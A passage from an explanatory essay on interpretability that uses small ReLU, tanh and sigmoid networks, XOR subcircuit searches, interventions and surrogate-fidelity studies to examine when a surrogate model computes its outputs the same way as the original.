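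Their construction uses two neurons that are always on. The last hidden layer receives the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative, so a neuron there with positive weights and a positive bias can't switch off. Suppose it receives p and q, and two of its neurons compute

A = 2p + q + 1 and B = p + 2q + 1

We can replace A with A′ = A + 0.1·B, which is 2.1p + 1.2q + 1.1 and also always positive. Wherever an output used A, it now uses A′ − 0.1·B, so no output changes for any input. Someone who labels neurons one at a time might describe A and A′ differently. But A′ and B together carry the same information as A and B, so the difference in mechanism is fairly mild.

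Another of their examples changes the order of the steps. The function min(0, max(x2 − x1 + 1, −x2)) has kinks along three rays that meet at (1, 0). For each ray, Grillo and Montúfar give a network in which a first-layer neuron produces that ray and the second layer produces the other two. Here are two of the three networks:

| First layer | Output | Value at (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x1), b = ReLU(x2) | ReLU(a − 2b − 1) − ReLU(a − b − 1) | 2 − 3 = −1 |
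| a = ReLU(x2 + 1), b = ReLU(2·x2 − x1 + 1) | −ReLU(a − b − 1) | −1 |

These networks also depend on exact weights. For less exceptional weights, a function can reveal how many steps its network takes. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights whose functions can't be computed by a network with fewer hidden layers, whatever its width, unless that network has exceptional weights. If the original model's weights are in that set, exact agreement everywhere would be good evidence that a ReLU surrogate has at least as many hidden layers as the original. But fitted surrogates agree only approximately, and a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate a deep one as closely as we like on any bounded region.

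### A surrogate with a different layout

The two-neuron example network is identifiable among two-neuron networks, but if a surrogate may also include a linear term, this one matches it everywhere:

2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6 + 2·ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2 − 3) − ReLU(3·x1 + x2 − 6)

Throughout the unit square, the original's first neuron is on and produces the whole output, while the corresponding neuron in the surrogate is off and the linear term produces the output. A theorem about two-neuron networks can't rule out this difference.

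### A copy with a missing part

Deleting the second neuron from a copy of the example network leaves 2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 3). This changes nothing in the unit square, because that neuron was always off there. At (3, 0), the copy gives 12 and the original gives 9. Despite the missing neuron, the copy computes its output on natural inputs in exactly the same way as the original.

The network ReLU(2·x1 + 1) + ReLU(5 − 4·x2) matches the original on the square but processes the two inputs separately.

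| Model | Neuron outputs at (0.5, 0.5) | Output at (0.5, 0.5) | Output at (3, 0) | Output at (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 and 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Second neuron deleted | 2.5 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Inputs processed separately | 2 and 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

Both copies give the same wrong answer at (3, 0), but only one of them works differently on natural inputs. A tester who saw only that wrong answer couldn't tell which copy was which.

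The mismatch at (−1, 0) is more informative. It arises because the neuron ReLU(2·x1 + 1), which is on for every natural input, is off there. If two ReLU networks agree exactly on a region, they can start to disagree only where a neuron in one of them switches on or off. Someone with both sets of weights can therefore find the neuron responsible and check whether it contributes to the output on natural inputs.

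Even that isn't conclusive. The linear surrogate 2·x1 − 4·x2 + 6 starts to disagree with the original where the first neuron switches off, and that neuron contributes on natural inputs. Yet on the square, the surrogate computes essentially the same weighted sum as the original.

How a surrogate was made can also help explain why it disagrees with the original model. Friedman and colleagues simplified their bracket-matching transformers by discarding parts of an attention head, so the simplified models' failures on new patterns probably reflect missing information rather than a new algorithm. We can't assume this about a surrogate trained from scratch.

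### Several subcircuits for XOR

Researchers also delete parts of a network to find out which ones matter. If the remaining subcircuit still performs the task, they may treat it as an explanation of how the whole network does so. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested whether such explanations are unique, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate could be listed. One strategy was to find a working subcircuit and then interpret it, and the other was to start with an algorithm and look for places where the network might implement it. Neither gave a unique explanation in any case tested.

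In 2026, unruly abstractions published a series of blog posts on how to choose among the candidates. The main example was a network with two inputs and two small hidden layers of tanh neurons, trained to compute XOR. An exhaustive search found several sets of neurons that gave the right answer on all four possible inputs without the rest of the network. For each set, several choices of connections also worked. Choosing the subcircuit with the fewest connections didn't narrow them to one, because some had equally few connections in different arrangements.

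The next tests used other inputs. Some added noise to the zeros and ones, and others scaled the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), where the answer should still be 1. These tests couldn't clearly separate the two leading candidates, subcircuits 34 and 44. Under noise, subcircuit 34 agreed with the full network's answers more often, but near (0, 0) the raw outputs of subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's more closely.

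The results also depended on how the full network was trained. The first network was trained on inputs with added noise (standard deviation 0.2). In a second network, trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits differed more, but their rankings conflicted across tests. Subcircuit 44 was more robust to noise than subcircuit 47 but did worse on stretched inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network under noise.

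A likely reason is that noisy training covers much more of the boundary between the two answers. Without noise, training fixes the answers only at the four corners of a square, so the network's subcircuits can differ greatly elsewhere, and which one performs best depends on where we test. This is one toy task, and the posts present the pattern as suggestive. But the task is about as easy as possible, since the correct function is known and a computer can check every candidate.

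### The dispute over faithfulness

If all the subcircuits give the right answers, it may not matter which one is right. In the discussion of the cross-layer transcoder study, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about off-distribution behavior. On this view, faithfulness has a clear practical purpose, and we can test it by running both models on new inputs. The reader suggested trying the study's XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1.

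The team replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim. One program might multiply whole numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Like the two sorting algorithms, they would give the same output for every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The difference would matter to someone who wants to check that a model carries out a calculation step by step, or to change one of the steps.

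A defender of the first view can answer that these are also predictions, about what happens when someone changes the model instead of its input. That is a good answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that testing new inputs is enough.

The stronger claim is also difficult because it requires deciding which steps count. The two formulas for max(x, y) use different intermediate quantities, but at a coarser level both compare two numbers and return the larger. A network may also fit several detailed descriptions equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the possibility that a network implements one particular algorithm, but argues that recovering it requires evidence that singles it out, which current methods often don't provide. Some methods even produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

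The paper's own position is that an explanation only has to hold for a stated set of questions. Researchers should specify the questions, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. These choices objectively determine which explanation is best, though several may tie. For questions about outputs in the unit square, for instance, the original example network ties with both copies in the table above.

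Researchers could choose questions that favor the explanation they already prefer. According to the paper, its framework doesn't prevent this, and researchers need only disclose their choice. The paper also shows that dropping questions can't break a tie between explanations that answer all of them correctly, because each explanation still answers the remaining questions correctly. A harder problem is that people often use an explanation to predict what will happen in situations the questions don't cover, and a surrogate's accuracy on the listed questions doesn't guarantee accuracy in those situations.

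This third position can accommodate the other two. Someone who cares only about off-distribution behavior can list questions about outputs on new inputs, and someone who cares about intermediate steps can add questions about what happens inside the network.

### Reading the hidden layers

Seeing the hidden layers' outputs makes it much easier to determine a network's weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove this for networks whose activation function is analytic, one-to-one and not a polynomial, such as the sigmoid or tanh. If we observe every layer's outputs on more inputs than the widest layer has neurons, counting the input and output layers, we can determine the weights exactly for almost any choice of inputs and almost all weights. The order of the neurons is not ambiguous, because we can see which neuron gives which output.

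The proof works one layer at a time. From a neuron's output we can calculate its sum, and each sum gives one linear equation for the neuron's weights and bias. Suppose we replace ReLU with the sigmoid in the example network and try three inputs:

| Input | First neuron's output | Its sum | Second neuron's output | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | 0.0025 | −6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.982 | 4 | 0.047 | −3 |
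| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.0067 | −5 |

Each neuron's sum at (0, 0) is its bias. The first neuron's sum rises by 1 when x1 goes from 0 to 1 and falls by 2 when x2 goes from 0 to 1, so its weights are 1 and −2. The second neuron's weights are 3 and 1. The neurons' outputs on the same three inputs then determine the weights of the output layer. When only the network's outputs are known, the corresponding theorem requires 19 inputs.

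With ReLU neurons, the second neuron would output 0 in all three rows, so we would learn only that its sum isn't positive. Hidden outputs still help with ReLU networks, but less. Sarangi and colleagues' guarantee of approximate agreement needs a sample size proportional to q·ln(q) if we can see the hidden layers, or L·q·ln(q) if we can't, where q is the number of parameters and L the number of layers.

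Observing a network's internal activations still doesn't determine the weight on a pixel that is black in every input. The theorem also compares networks with the same layout. The cross-layer transcoder matched the original network's output at every layer but skipped one of its steps. Because a surrogate can match the original's values while calculating them differently, we also need to know how each value depends on the earlier ones.

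### Changing internal states

We can test these dependencies by setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and watching what happens to the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple case. The input X is 0 or 1, and two internal quantities, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, so it always equals X. A subcircuit that keeps only A, or only B, also outputs X. If we preferred simpler explanations, we would wrongly reject the full circuit and still couldn't choose between the two smaller ones, because A and B play identical roles.

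| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the full circuit matches the original under the interventions. But on every input, A and B both equal X, so setting A to 1 while B is 0 creates a state that no input produces.

The main objection to interventions is that a network's response to an unnatural state may tell us little about how it handles natural inputs, just as deleting the example network's second neuron matters only outside the square. In the two-path circuit, however, all three explanations agree on every natural state, so only an unnatural one can distinguish them. The distinction matters only if we want to know what would happen if one of the paths failed.

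*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, a later post in the XOR series, ran into the same difficulty. When the interventions kept neurons close to their normal values, subcircuit 34 matched the full network's responses slightly better than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values inside the subcircuits were much less useful. Most subcircuits passed, probably because tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so they all ended up in nearly the same state. When neurons outside the subcircuits were set to extreme values, every subcircuit failed.

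Interventions are more natural when they use values that the network produces on some other input. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* ran the XOR network on pairs of inputs and transplanted neuron outputs from one run into the other. When it transplanted only the subcircuit's neurons, several candidates got perfect scores. When it transplanted only the remaining neurons, subcircuit 34 scored highest, but all the leading ways of connecting that subcircuit's neurons still scored the same. Each transplanted value was natural on its own, but the combinations could still be unnatural, such as A = 1 with B = 0.

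In a larger network, we may not know which interventions would separate the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that removing a component may leave the output unchanged because another component compensates for it. Even when one explanation scores high, an incompatible one may score just as high.

### Three levels of surrogate fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues organize tests of agreement between models into three levels. Comparing two models' answers measures prediction fidelity, and comparing how those answers change when parts of the prompt are deleted measures attribution fidelity. Comparing the models' internal computations measures mechanistic fidelity, which requires access to the internals of both. Their experiments used existing language models as surrogates, none of which had been fitted to another.

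In these models, the leaning toward "yes" over "no" corresponds to a fixed direction in the final internal state. Deleting a sentence moves that state, and the change in leaning is

(distance moved) × (cosine of the angle between the movement and the yes/no direction) × (a constant for each model)

Two models can therefore change by the same amount after a deletion but in different directions. The team measured all three levels for five open models.

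| What they compared | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Leaning toward "yes" | 0.650 |
| Change in leaning after a deletion | 0.399 |
| Average attention to each part of the prompt | 0.904 |
| Distance the internal state moved | 0.843 |
| Cosine with the yes/no direction | 0.201 |

The models attended to the same parts of the prompt, but their attention barely predicted which deletions mattered. The median squared correlation between one model's attention and another's changes in leaning was 0.005. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models reach their answers in the same way, even though finding these patterns requires looking inside the models.

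Attribution fidelity isn't always the stricter test. Across all eleven models in the study, on questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the median correlation was only about 0.2 for leanings but above 0.5 for changes in leaning. This is partly because selecting only correct answers leaves less variation in the leanings to correlate.

A surrogate can also be useful for some prompts and not others. The team used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On that first group, random guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and choosing a sentence by simple word overlap would have been right 63% of the time.

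The objection to interventions still partly applies to deletions, since a passage with a sentence missing may be unlike anything the models normally read. Chlenski and colleagues suggest also trying changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.
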